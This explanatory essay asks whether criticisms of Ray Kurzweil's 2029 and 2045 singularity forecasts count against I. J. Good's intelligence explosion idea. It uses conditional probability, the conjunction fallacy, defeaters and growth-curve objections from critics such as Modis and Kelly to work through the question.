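# Does a critique of Kurzweil's singularity timeline count against an intelligence explosion in general?

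## What Kurzweil predicts and what an intelligence explosion is

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He later predicted that around 2045 people will merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence a millionfold, an event he calls the Singularity. The older idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one. Writers use the word "singularity" for both ideas, and often shift from one to the other when arguing about the future of AI.

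AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 and finds no good reason in the calculation for preferring that year to one in the early 2030s. AI Impacts is a group that studies forecasts about AI. A reader who accepts this sound criticism might also dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion. Whether that is justified depends on how much the idea has in common with Kurzweil's prediction, and they share less than the name "singularity" suggests.

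People do apply criticism of Kurzweil to newer claims. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the Australian economist John Quiggin reprinted a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thought the book had anticipated most of what people now say about AI. He directs readers to the end of the review, which discusses falling computer prices and how demand responds to them. That part may well apply to any forecast of growth driven by AI. But his complaints that nanotechnology has delivered little, and that Kurzweil takes a vast range of pills to hold off middle age, don't affect Good's argument.

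### Kurzweil's scenario

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the 2024 sequel to the book Quiggin reviewed, Kurzweil keeps both dates. He expects an AI to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. He thinks a machine able to pass would have to pretend to be less capable than it is, since instant answers to every math problem would reveal that it was a machine. So in his scenario, AI is already far beyond the best people in most fields by 2029, and hardly any time separates human-level AI from superhuman AI.

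The 2045 date has more to do with people. During the 2030s, Kurzweil writes, technology will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he credits with abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects the artificial part of a person's mind to grow to thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and the expansion to reach many millions-fold by 2045. In MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he again gives 2045 as the year of full merger, and in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he still describes AI as an extension of its makers: "It did not come from Mars. We created that." He expects growth rates to stay finite, and uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too large for present-day minds to take in.

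Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so capability multiplies by a constant factor each year instead of growing by a constant amount. As computing gets cheaper, firms also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises, which he calls double exponential growth. Each technique eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such technique in computing, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 without ending the larger trend. He applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole, and even to biological evolution. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles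 every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of its first years.

To predict a year from a law of this kind, Kurzweil has to say how much computing is enough. For 2029, he used about a trillion calculations per second, his estimate of what it takes to match a person. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he took the year from his chart of how much computing a dollar buys.

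According to AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on how much computing capacity the world adds each year. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars should buy 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world spends 10¹² dollars a year on computing, that makes 10⁹ such purchases, or 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity each year. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains combined have the same capacity. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars should buy 10²⁶ computations per second. The capacity added in one year would then be a billion times that of all human brains, and Kurzweil places the Singularity at that point.

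The weak point in Kurzweil's prediction is the requirement that machine intelligence reach a billion times that of all humanity. AI Impacts sees no reason why machines merely equal to humanity would not also cause a profound disruption. A billionfold gain between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would also take about thirty doublings, or one every five or six months, while Kurzweil put the current pace at one every sixteen months in his 2024 book. He also grants that hardware is not sufficient, and counts on progress in scanning and modeling the brain to supply the software in time. Other critics dispute the exponential curves themselves.

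### Good's argument

Good's argument uses none of these numbers. It is only a few sentences long, and Kurzweil quotes it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person could. Since people managed to build it, it should manage to build something better still, a step Good leaves implicit. The new machine would in turn be a better designer than its predecessor, and the process would repeat. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

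The argument depends on two conditions. First, somebody has to build the first such machine, by whatever method. Second, each round of improvement has to make the next one possible, with the designers improving at least as fast as the work gets harder. The mathematics of the feedback loop addresses the second condition. The argument does not depend on merging with machines, and the price of computing matters only to the extent that cheap computing helps someone build the first machine.

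In the same 1965 paper, Good predicted that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but no step in his argument for an intelligence explosion relied on it.

### Three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took up Good's idea, complained about the confusion in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

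Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how different the future will be. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

The event horizon school is associated with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer whom Yudkowsky credits with coining the term "singularity". Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all progress so far, and that the future will then be different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as that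 mind, just as predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at its level.

Good and Yudkowsky represent the intelligence explosion view. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. This covers brain implants as well as AI. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. On this version, progress runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

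Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Accelerating technology brings smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds speed up technology and make its course harder to foresee. But someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 is predicting something that nobody can predict if Vinge's strong claim is true. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after the designers have become enormously faster, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion.

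A critique of Kurzweil's curves is not in itself a reason to dismiss an intelligence explosion. The strong version of Good's loop implies that those curves are wrong from the moment the loop starts, so a critic who says they are wrong does not weaken the case for the loop. But Kurzweil's law and Good's loop both depend on the core claim of accelerating change, that better tools speed up research. A successful objection to that claim would count against both.

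### Four claims and what follows from what

Yudkowsky's schools are bundles of ideas. For weighing evidence it helps to have single claims, and four of them cover most of the ground.

- **K** is Kurzweil's scenario: human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, reached through continued exponential trends and the merging of people with machines.
- **S**, for superhuman AI, is the claim that AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work arrives by some route before a stated year, such as 2100.
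- **X**, for intelligence explosion, is the claim that AI able to improve AI sets off a feedback loop that quickly leads to far more capable AI.
- **R**, for rapid change, is the claim that AI changes the economy and society much faster than past technologies did, with or without an intelligence explosion.

K implies S, since Kurzweil expects superhuman AI well before 2045. It also implies R, because he predicts that human life will be transformed within a couple of decades. The relation between K and X is less clear. Kurzweil's 2005 book describes machine intelligence improving its own design in a faster and faster cycle, which sounds just like Good's idea. But Kurzweil then remarks that this cycle is "exactly what is predicted by the formula" for continued acceleration. Unaided people would at some point become too slow to sustain the exponential trend, and self-improving machines allow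 it to continue. In Yudkowsky's strong version of Good's idea, the cycle instead makes progress depart from the earlier trend. K therefore includes X if a very steep exponential counts as an explosion, but not if an explosion requires a break with the earlier trend.

Superhuman AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion. Researchers might reach it through decades of ordinary work and then find that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last, however clever the machines doing the research. It could also arrive quickly without a self-improvement loop. According to AISafety.info, an educational site, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce leaps big enough to reach superhuman AI before self-improvement matters. An intelligence explosion doesn't have to be sudden. The same site reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers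 one "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual transition to superintelligence.

The intelligence explosion claim also does not include a date for when AI able to improve AI will exist. It implies Kurzweil's singularity prediction only if the self-improvement loop starts before the year he gives and continues far enough.

R has the fewest technical requirements. AI that never surpassed good human professionals could still disrupt an economy if it were cheap and firms adopted it within a few years. Some people now use "singularity" to mean little more than this. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley leaders say the world has entered a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. That could be true without a merger or a feedback loop. Superhuman AI could also exist for years while laws, costs or caution kept it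 out of most workplaces, so neither S nor X guarantees R.

| If this is true | does S follow? | does X follow? | does R follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
| S | – | No | No |
| X | Only if the loop starts in time and goes far enough | – | No |
| R | No | No | – |

K implies that superhuman AI will arrive before 2100, so showing that it will not would also refute K. But none of the other three claims in the table implies K, so refuting K refutes none of them.

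### Some terms from probability

Evidence can make a claim less likely without refuting it, so the table doesn't show how much a reader should change their mind. Working that out requires two ideas from probability.

The conditional probability P(A | B) is how likely A is if B is true. P(S | K) is 1 because K implies S. The table does not specify P(S | not K), the chance of superhuman AI by the stated year if Kurzweil's scenario fails. It could be high or low, depending on why the scenario failed and what other ways there are to reach superhuman AI.

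The other idea is that evidence favors whichever hypothesis made it more likely. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 10 percent chance of having flu, then finds a fever. Of people with flu, 80 percent have a fever, compared with 20 percent of the doctor's other patients. Out of a hundred patients with the same initial chance of flu, eight would have flu and a fever, and eighteen would have a fever without flu. The fever therefore raises the chance of flu from 10 percent to eight in twenty-six, or about 31 percent. If fever were equally common in both groups, finding it would not change the chance of flu.

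I. J. Good was a Bayesian statistician, meaning he treated a probability as a degree of belief and revised it as evidence came in. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability, because no evidence can change a belief that starts at exactly zero.

A gap in Kurzweil's calculation of the 2045 date is about as likely to turn up whether or not AI will one day set off an intelligence explosion, so finding one should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether an explosion will happen. Evidence that AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it would be much more likely if no explosion is coming. It would therefore count heavily against an explosion, even if all of Kurzweil's dates had been right so far.

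## How far the failure of one scenario lowers the chance of the general claim

Someone who rejects Kurzweil's scenario may argue that if it comes true, superhuman AI will arrive before 2100. It won't come true, they say, and therefore superhuman AI won't arrive before 2100. Logicians call this denying the antecedent (the "if" part of a conditional statement). It is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. His scenario would fail if human-level AI arrived in 2034 instead of 2029, or if nobody ever connected a neocortex to the cloud, but superhuman AI could still exist by 2060 in either case.

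The usual explanation for this mistake is that people tend to read a conditional as holding in both directions, so that "if K, then S" becomes "S only if K". *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) traces this explanation back to Aristotle. Everyday speech encourages the two-way reading. A parent who tells a child "if you finish your homework, you can watch a film" normally also means that there will be no film otherwise. Kurzweil's readers have a further reason to make the mistake. He presents exponential trends as the force behind nearly everything he predicts, so it is easy to conclude that there would be no superhuman AI without them.

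Some philosophers, including Stone, defend a weaker form of the argument. As Godden and Zenker discuss, Stone reasons that if the truth of the antecedent makes the consequent more likely, its falsity should make the consequent less likely, sometimes by enough to matter. They reply that the conditional alone doesn't determine how much less likely, because that also depends on facts missing from the argument, such as how often the consequent occurs without the antecedent. Refuting Kurzweil's scenario, K, therefore lowers the chance of S, but knowing that K implies S isn't enough to work out by how much.

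### How much belief in S rests on K

Suppose a reader gives superhuman AI by 2100 a 60 percent chance and Kurzweil's scenario, which implies it, a 5 percent chance. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, 60 contain superhuman AI by 2100, and 5 of those 60 match Kurzweil's scenario. If the reader learns only that Kurzweil's scenario is false, those 5 futures drop out. Of the 95 that remain, 55 contain superhuman AI by 2100, so its chance falls to about 58 percent.

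The same steps work for other numbers. Because K implies S, the chance that S is true and K is false is P(S) − P(K). The chance that K is false is 1 − P(K). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance of S once K has failed:

P(S | not K) = (P(S) − P(K)) / (1 − P(K))

A second reader also gives S a 60 percent chance, but gives K 50 percent. For this reader the formula yields (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), which is 20 percent. The two readers agreed on the chance of superhuman AI before the refutation, but afterwards the first is at 58 percent and the second at 20. The whole gap arises because Kurzweil's scenario accounted for 5 of the first reader's 60 percentage points and 50 of the second's. Both are therefore right to respond differently to the same sound critique, the first by barely changing their estimate and the second by lowering it sharply.

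Learning only that K is false lowers the probability of S by P(K) × (1 − P(S)) / (1 − P(K)). This amount can't be negative, so S never becomes more likely. The drop is small whenever K was unlikely to begin with.

Critics rarely prove K false. More often they make it less likely, which lowers the chance of S by less than a disproof would. Suppose a critique halves the chance of K but doesn't change the chance of S if K is false. The second reader's chance of K falls from 50 to 25 percent. For this reader, S is certain if K is true and has a 20 percent chance if K is false, so the total chance of S is 25 percent plus 20 percent of the remaining 75, or 40 percent. The first reader's chance of K falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance of S only falls to about 59 percent.

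These examples also show that "evidence against" has two meanings. *Confirmation and Relevance* (1975), by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, explains the ambiguity using Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). To say that evidence confirms a hypothesis may mean that the hypothesis is now highly probable, or only that it is more probable than before. Salmon gives an example from Karl Popper in which someone rolls a fair die and announces that the number is even. This raises the chance of a six from one in six to one in three, and lowers the chance of any other number from five in six to two in three. The evidence favors a six, but a six is still only half as likely as the alternative. Refuting K counts against S for both of the readers above in the sense that S becomes less probable, but S becomes improbable only for the second reader.

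### When a critique says why the scenario fails

The formula applies when a reader learns only that K is false. Real critiques usually give a reason, which may itself be evidence about S. For the reader who started at 60 percent for S and 5 percent for K, strong evidence that surgeons won't be able to link brains to computers by 2045 would rule out K. It would have little bearing on most of the other 55 futures that contain superhuman AI, so S would stay near 58 percent. Evidence that no machine can do original research would rule out K and most of those 55 futures too.

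A discovery can even refute K and make S more likely. Suppose the same reader sees convincing evidence that superhuman AI will arrive in 2033, from a program that doesn't need brain implants, and that human-level AI won't arrive before 2031. K's 2029 date is then wrong, so K is false, but S is nearly certain. This is consistent with the rule that the bare failure of K never raises the probability of S, because the reader has learned much more than that K fails.

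Evidence against Kurzweil's scenario (K) need not be evidence against the general claim (S), even though S follows from K. Philosophers once took the opposite for granted. Carl Gustav Hempel's conditions for any theory of confirmation included the rule that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. As Salmon explains, Carnap showed that this rule is wrong when "confirms" means "makes more probable". The matching rule, that evidence against a hypothesis is also evidence against everything that follows from it, is wrong too.

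For an intelligence explosion, the numerator of the formula becomes the chance of X minus the chance that K and X are both true, because K doesn't clearly imply X. Suppose a reader gives X a 30 percent chance and K a 5 percent chance. If a steep enough exponential counts as an explosion, K implies X, and refuting K lowers the chance of X from 30 percent to 25/95, or about 26 percent. If an explosion has to break with the earlier trend, K excludes X, and refuting K raises the chance of X to 30/95, or about 32 percent. For someone who thought K unlikely from the start, its failure changes the chance of X by a few points at most, and the direction depends on what counts as an explosion.

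### Why a detailed scenario seems likely

So it matters how much probability a person gives K in the first place, and there is good evidence that people give detailed scenarios too much. By the conjunction rule, the chance that two claims are both true can't exceed the chance that either one is true, because every case in which both hold is also a case in which each holds. K combines at least four claims: the 2029 date, the 2045 date, the continuing exponential trends and the merger of people with machines. Someone who gives the first claim 70 percent, and each later one 70 percent assuming the earlier ones are true, has to give the whole scenario 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent.

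Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read a description of Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who is single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

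The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded the first statement to plainly cover feminist and non-feminist bank tellers alike. Of 75 students, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. People may also hear "probable" as something like "believable", so the experimenters instead asked 60 students which statement they would bet on for a chance to win $10, and 56 percent still made the wrong choice. Training in statistics helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error.

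Two other experiments in the same paper used predictions more like Kurzweil's. In one, 245 students in April 1982 estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2 percent. The other half were given one of the many ways this could happen, an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown, and their average was 3.1 percent.

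The other experiment took place that July at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and averaged 0.14 percent. Another group judged the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and averaged 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. The misreading suggested for Linda can't explain this result. As *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out, each group saw only one of the statements, so nobody had reason to read the shorter one as a suspension without an invasion.

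Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error in the Linda problem to resemblance, because a feminist bank teller fits the description better than a bank teller does. In the forecasts, they attribute it to the causal story. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs than how likely both are to occur. A breakdown in relations is quite likely if the Soviet Union invades Poland, and that impression raises the estimate that both will happen. For the same reason, a lawyer who adds a guess about the motive can make a case more convincing, although the guess can only make it less probable.

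Kurzweil's scenario has many such links. Cheaper computing leads to better models of the brain, which lead to human-level AI, which helps to build the devices that connect people to the cloud. Because each step causes the next, a reader may find the whole scenario more convincing than the bare claim that somebody will build superhuman AI by 2100. Some readers might put K at 50 percent and S at 40 percent. The formula then gives minus 20 percent, which is impossible. The error is in the two starting numbers, since a claim can't be more likely than something it implies.

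People can also make the reverse error and underrate S. Tversky and Kahneman note that judging by scenarios favors an outcome that a chain of likely steps would produce over an equally probable one that can come about in many ways, each unlikely. Superhuman AI "by some route" is an outcome of the second kind, with its probability spread over many possible histories, most of which no book has described. A person who has read one vivid history may therefore overrate K and underrate S, so that when K fails, S seems to have almost no chance left. People make the conjunction error much less often when they think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities, which is a good reason to go through a hundred imagined futures before using the formula.

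This reasoning applies to skeptics about AI as well as optimists. A scenario in which AI progress stops in 2031 because of a chip shortage, a financial crash and new laws is less probable than the general claim that progress will stop.

### Objections that take away a reason

So far the critic has shown that K is false, or at least less likely. Many objections to Kurzweil show only that his argument fails, not that his conclusion is false.

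The philosopher John Pollock had terms for this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a rebutting objection gives a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting objection gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the particular case. Suppose someone believes a wall is red because it looks red. If the painter says she painted it white, that is a rebutting objection. If a red lamp turns out to be shining on the wall, that is an undercutting objection. The wall could still be red, since a red wall would also look red under the lamp.

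AI Impacts' criticism of the 2045 date gives a reason to doubt that Kurzweil's calculation singles out 2045, but no reason to think that 2045 is the wrong year. To rebut Kurzweil's scenario (K), a critic needs something like a failed date. If 2029 ended without human-level AI, K would be false, however good the argument for it had seemed. Rebutting the general claim (S) requires evidence that every route will fail or take too long.

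When an argument is undercut, a reader who was persuaded by it should return to what they believed before they heard it. Suppose someone gave superhuman AI by 2100 a 25 percent chance, then read Kurzweil and went up to 60 percent purely because of his exponential curves. If a critic persuades them that the curves support nothing, they should go back to 25 percent. Dropping to zero would treat the loss of one argument in favor as a decisive argument against. Staying at 60 would also be a mistake, since nothing now supports the extra 35 points. If they had meanwhile found another reason to expect superhuman AI by 2100, they should keep whatever that reason added.

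The formula for P(S | not K) would give this reader the wrong answer because it assumes that K is false. When the case for K is undercut, K also returns to its earlier probability, which may have been 3 or 10 percent but is unlikely to have been zero.

Godden and Walton (2004) argue in *Denying the Antecedent as a Legitimate Argumentative Strategy* that denying the antecedent can be a fair reply in a debate to someone who has made a claim, and that it returns the burden of proof to that person. If an enthusiast defends superhuman AI only by pointing to Kurzweil's curves, a critic can fairly answer that the curves won't continue, and wait for a better argument. The critic has then shown that the enthusiast hasn't made a case. The same reply has no force against someone whose reasons for expecting superhuman AI don't depend on the curves.

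People therefore need some idea of what their beliefs rest on. Philosophers disagree about whether undercutting itself requires this. According to Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, Scott Sturgeon holds that an undercutting objection has an effect only if the person also has a belief about what the challenged belief is based on. Casullo rejects this and defends Pollock's account. In practice, though, someone who can't remember whether they expect superhuman AI because of Kurzweil's charts or because of AI systems they have used will have trouble deciding how much to revise that expectation when the charts turn out to be worthless.

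Failed arguments for a claim are some evidence against it if able people have looked hard for a good argument and would probably have found one if the claim were true. This takes many failed arguments. Kurzweil's calculation is only one, and it ties a broad idea to one particular year, so its failure alone is very weak evidence of this kind.

### Evidence against each route and for superhuman AI

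S is the claim that at least one route works. Finding evidence against each route in turn usually lowers the probability of S, but it doesn't have to. Carnap found that the same evidence can make each of two hypotheses more probable while making it less probable that at least one of them is true. Salmon notes that evidence can also make each of two hypotheses less probable while making it more probable that at least one is true.

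In his medical example, a quick examination makes it 98 percent certain that a patient named Jones has pneumonia. The chance of the viral kind is 50 percent, the chance of the bacterial kind is 50 percent, and the chance of both is 2 percent. Jones then has a further test, which is good at detecting the rare patients who have both. A positive result raises the chance of each kind to 90 percent and the chance of both to 89 percent. The chance that Jones has pneumonia at all falls to 90 + 90 − 89, or 91 percent, even though each kind has become much more likely.

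Adding the chances of the two kinds counts twice the patients who have both, so we subtract the overlap once. The test raised the two chances by 80 points in total but raised the overlap by 87, so the chance of having at least one kind fell by 7 points.

For superhuman AI the reversed case matters. Take two routes, trained neural networks and the emulation of a brain, meaning a detailed simulation of one on a computer. Suppose that the world's funders are giving moderate support to both. Then they announce that they will choose one of the two, put all the money into it and abandon the other. A reader might revise their estimates like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

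| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first route succeeds | 10% | 30% |
| Only the second route succeeds | 10% | 30% |
| Both succeed | 30% | 0% |
| Neither succeeds | 50% | 40% |
| **The first route succeeds** | 40% | 30% |
| **The second route succeeds** | 40% | 30% |
| **At least one succeeds** | 50% | 60% |

Each route has become less likely to succeed, because it may be the one that loses its funding. A specialist in either could correctly say the news was bad for their field. But the chosen route will have far more money than before, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50 to 60 percent. The two routes' individual chances of success fall by a total of 20 percentage points, but the chance that both succeed falls by 30. S needs only one success, and before the news much of its probability came from futures in which both routes worked.

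Salmon admits that he has no example of this sort from the history of science, and his analysis suggests why it is unusual. It happens only when new evidence changes how the hypotheses bear on each other. If two routes could never both succeed, evidence that lowers the probability of each must lower the probability of S, because the probability of both succeeding is already zero. The same is true if the routes are independent before and after the evidence comes in. In most disputes, then, evidence against every route is evidence against S, and someone who says otherwise should be able to identify which futures have become more or less likely. How strongly the evidence counts against S depends on how closely the success of each route is tied to the success of the others.

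Similarly, two objections that each lower the chance of a claim can together raise it. Salmon borrows an example from Carnap of a chess tournament with ten players, each equally likely to win. Five are local: two senior men, one junior man and two junior women. The five visitors are two junior men and three senior women. The chance that a woman wins is 50 percent. Learning that a local player won lowers it to 40 percent, and so does learning that a junior won. But two of the three local juniors are women, so learning both facts raises it to 67 percent.

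Objections to S therefore can't simply be added up. News that a leading AI laboratory had closed would count against superhuman AI arriving soon, and so would news that its main rival had closed. But if both closed in the same week, the most likely explanation might be that they had merged, and a merger might not count against superhuman AI arriving soon.

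## Objections to Kurzweil's curves and to his record as a forecaster

Kurzweil's critics have attacked his charts, his past predictions and his motives. Most of their objections weaken his argument without showing that its conclusion is false. A few would also count against superhuman AI (S), an intelligence explosion (X) or rapid change (R). Critics often mix these broader objections with ones that apply only to Kurzweil's scenario (K).

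### How Kurzweil chose the points

Jaron Lanier (2001), a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could use the same method to plot Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and a run of bad luck with Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

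Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that adding data points only makes his trends clearer. He asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from around 1901 that offered more for the money than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, since anyone can add machines to the chart and see whether the trend holds. It works less well for Kurzweil's chart of milestones in the history of the universe, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone.

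Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had collected those milestones. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) says his own data were weak. One of his fourteen sets of milestones consisted of his own guesses, and another came to him without dates, so he supplied them. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth set, an average of thirteen of the others, and counted it as another independent source. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) adds that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself make milestones seem to cluster near the present. He gives the example of someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet.

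Luke Muehlhauser, in his *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, makes a similar complaint that Kurzweil shows the technologies that fit his law and leaves out those that don't. A reader of the review mentioned aircraft, whose speed record dated from 1976. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil answers that the law covers only information technologies, because storing or sending a bit takes hardly any resources. That answers the aircraft example, but his scenario also needs fast progress in medicine and in devices that link brains to computers. He holds that medicine became an information technology once biologists could read the genome.

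Selective charts are a good reason to doubt the general law, and therefore K. They have little bearing on S or X, because neither requires progress to have accelerated since the Big Bang.

### Growth that levels off

Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially. Growth follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic, in which the rate depends on how much growth has happened and how much remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass, then level off as they approach the number the field can feed.

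If M is the ceiling, a the steepness and t₀ the midpoint in time, the logistic curve is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = M e^(a(t − t₀)). Combining the two formulas gives X = E / (1 + E/M), so the curves stay close together for as long as E is small compared with the ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years:

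| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 10 million | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,014 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 32,661 | 24,681 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 949,060 | 91,294 |

After twenty years of data, the three curves differ by at most 1 percent. Few measurements of technology are that accurate, so someone looking at those data cannot tell which curve they are on. Twenty years later, the exponential is more than eleven times as high as the lower S-curve.

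This is a problem for Kurzweil, but also for Modis, because early data don't show where the ceiling is either. Modis tries to estimate the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the stage at which an exponential starts to look explosive. In his 2006 paper, he judged that world population, American oil production and Moore's law had each reached between 3 and 28 percent of their ceilings at that stage. If computing is now at its knee, as Kurzweil says, less than a hundredfold increase remains. But the position of a knee is a matter of opinion, as Modis points out, and his figure for Moore's law assumes that the law is about to end.

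Even Modis's ceiling leaves plenty of room for superhuman AI. He granted, for the sake of argument, that Kurzweil's trend would hold until 2045, and concluded that computers would never exceed 10²⁵ calculations per second, whereas Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, estimated that recreating every region of the human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, far more than the trillion he later used for 2029. A computer at Modis's ceiling would have a billion times that capacity. If Modis is right, Kurzweil's forecasts for the distant future are far too high, but S could easily be true.

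Kurzweil accepts that each computing technology follows an S-curve, and expects a new one to take over whenever the old one slows. Modis replies that the whole series follows a larger S-curve and will level off too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, for example, until none were left. Kurzweil agrees that physics limits computing too, but doesn't expect to reach that limit until late this century. They therefore disagree about how high the limit is, which more curve fitting won't resolve.

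Knowing how a technology works can help in forecasting it. Dan Luu followed the semiconductor industry's forecasts when Kurzweil was predicting ever-faster growth in computing. He recalls in *Futurist predictions* (2022) that semiconductor engineers already expected smaller transistors to soon stop bringing the usual performance gains, and that even undergraduate classes covered this.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the same argument about AI itself. It fits an S-curve to data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The S-curve fits better than METR's exponential, but it also has more adjustable parameters, so the comparison isn't rigorous. The paper predicts a plateau in the near future unless there is another breakthrough as large as the one that taught models to reason. AI has continued to improve quickly since the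 paper appeared in February 2026. Past data can't show whether another breakthrough is coming, just as nobody could have predicted the transistor from sales of vacuum tubes.

Modis's own forecasts have had mixed results. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that an exponential trend would have brought major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. His S-curve put the next one around 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet, years earlier than his curve predicted. He now expects the next milestone around 2050, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he still thinks a slowdown may begin soon.

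An eventual limit to growth is no evidence against an intelligence explosion. As Modis says, even ordinary explosions follow an S-curve, with a beginning, a peak and an end. Good's loop would also reach physical limits eventually, and the important question is how much intelligence would increase before then.

Another of Modis's arguments does apply beyond Kurzweil. Deaths from car accidents in the United States rose steeply until the mid-1920s, then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for decades while the number of cars kept growing. He concludes that societies bring runaway trends under control, often without anyone planning it. If they did the same with AI, both X and R would be less likely. But car deaths rose for about 25 years before leveling off, and an intelligence explosion might leave societies much less time.

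### Why an exponential has no special date

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no point where a singularity could happen. On an ordinary chart, the curve seems to shoot upward just before the right-hand edge. If the chart is extended by ten years, that stretch looks flat and the steep rise appears at the new edge. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

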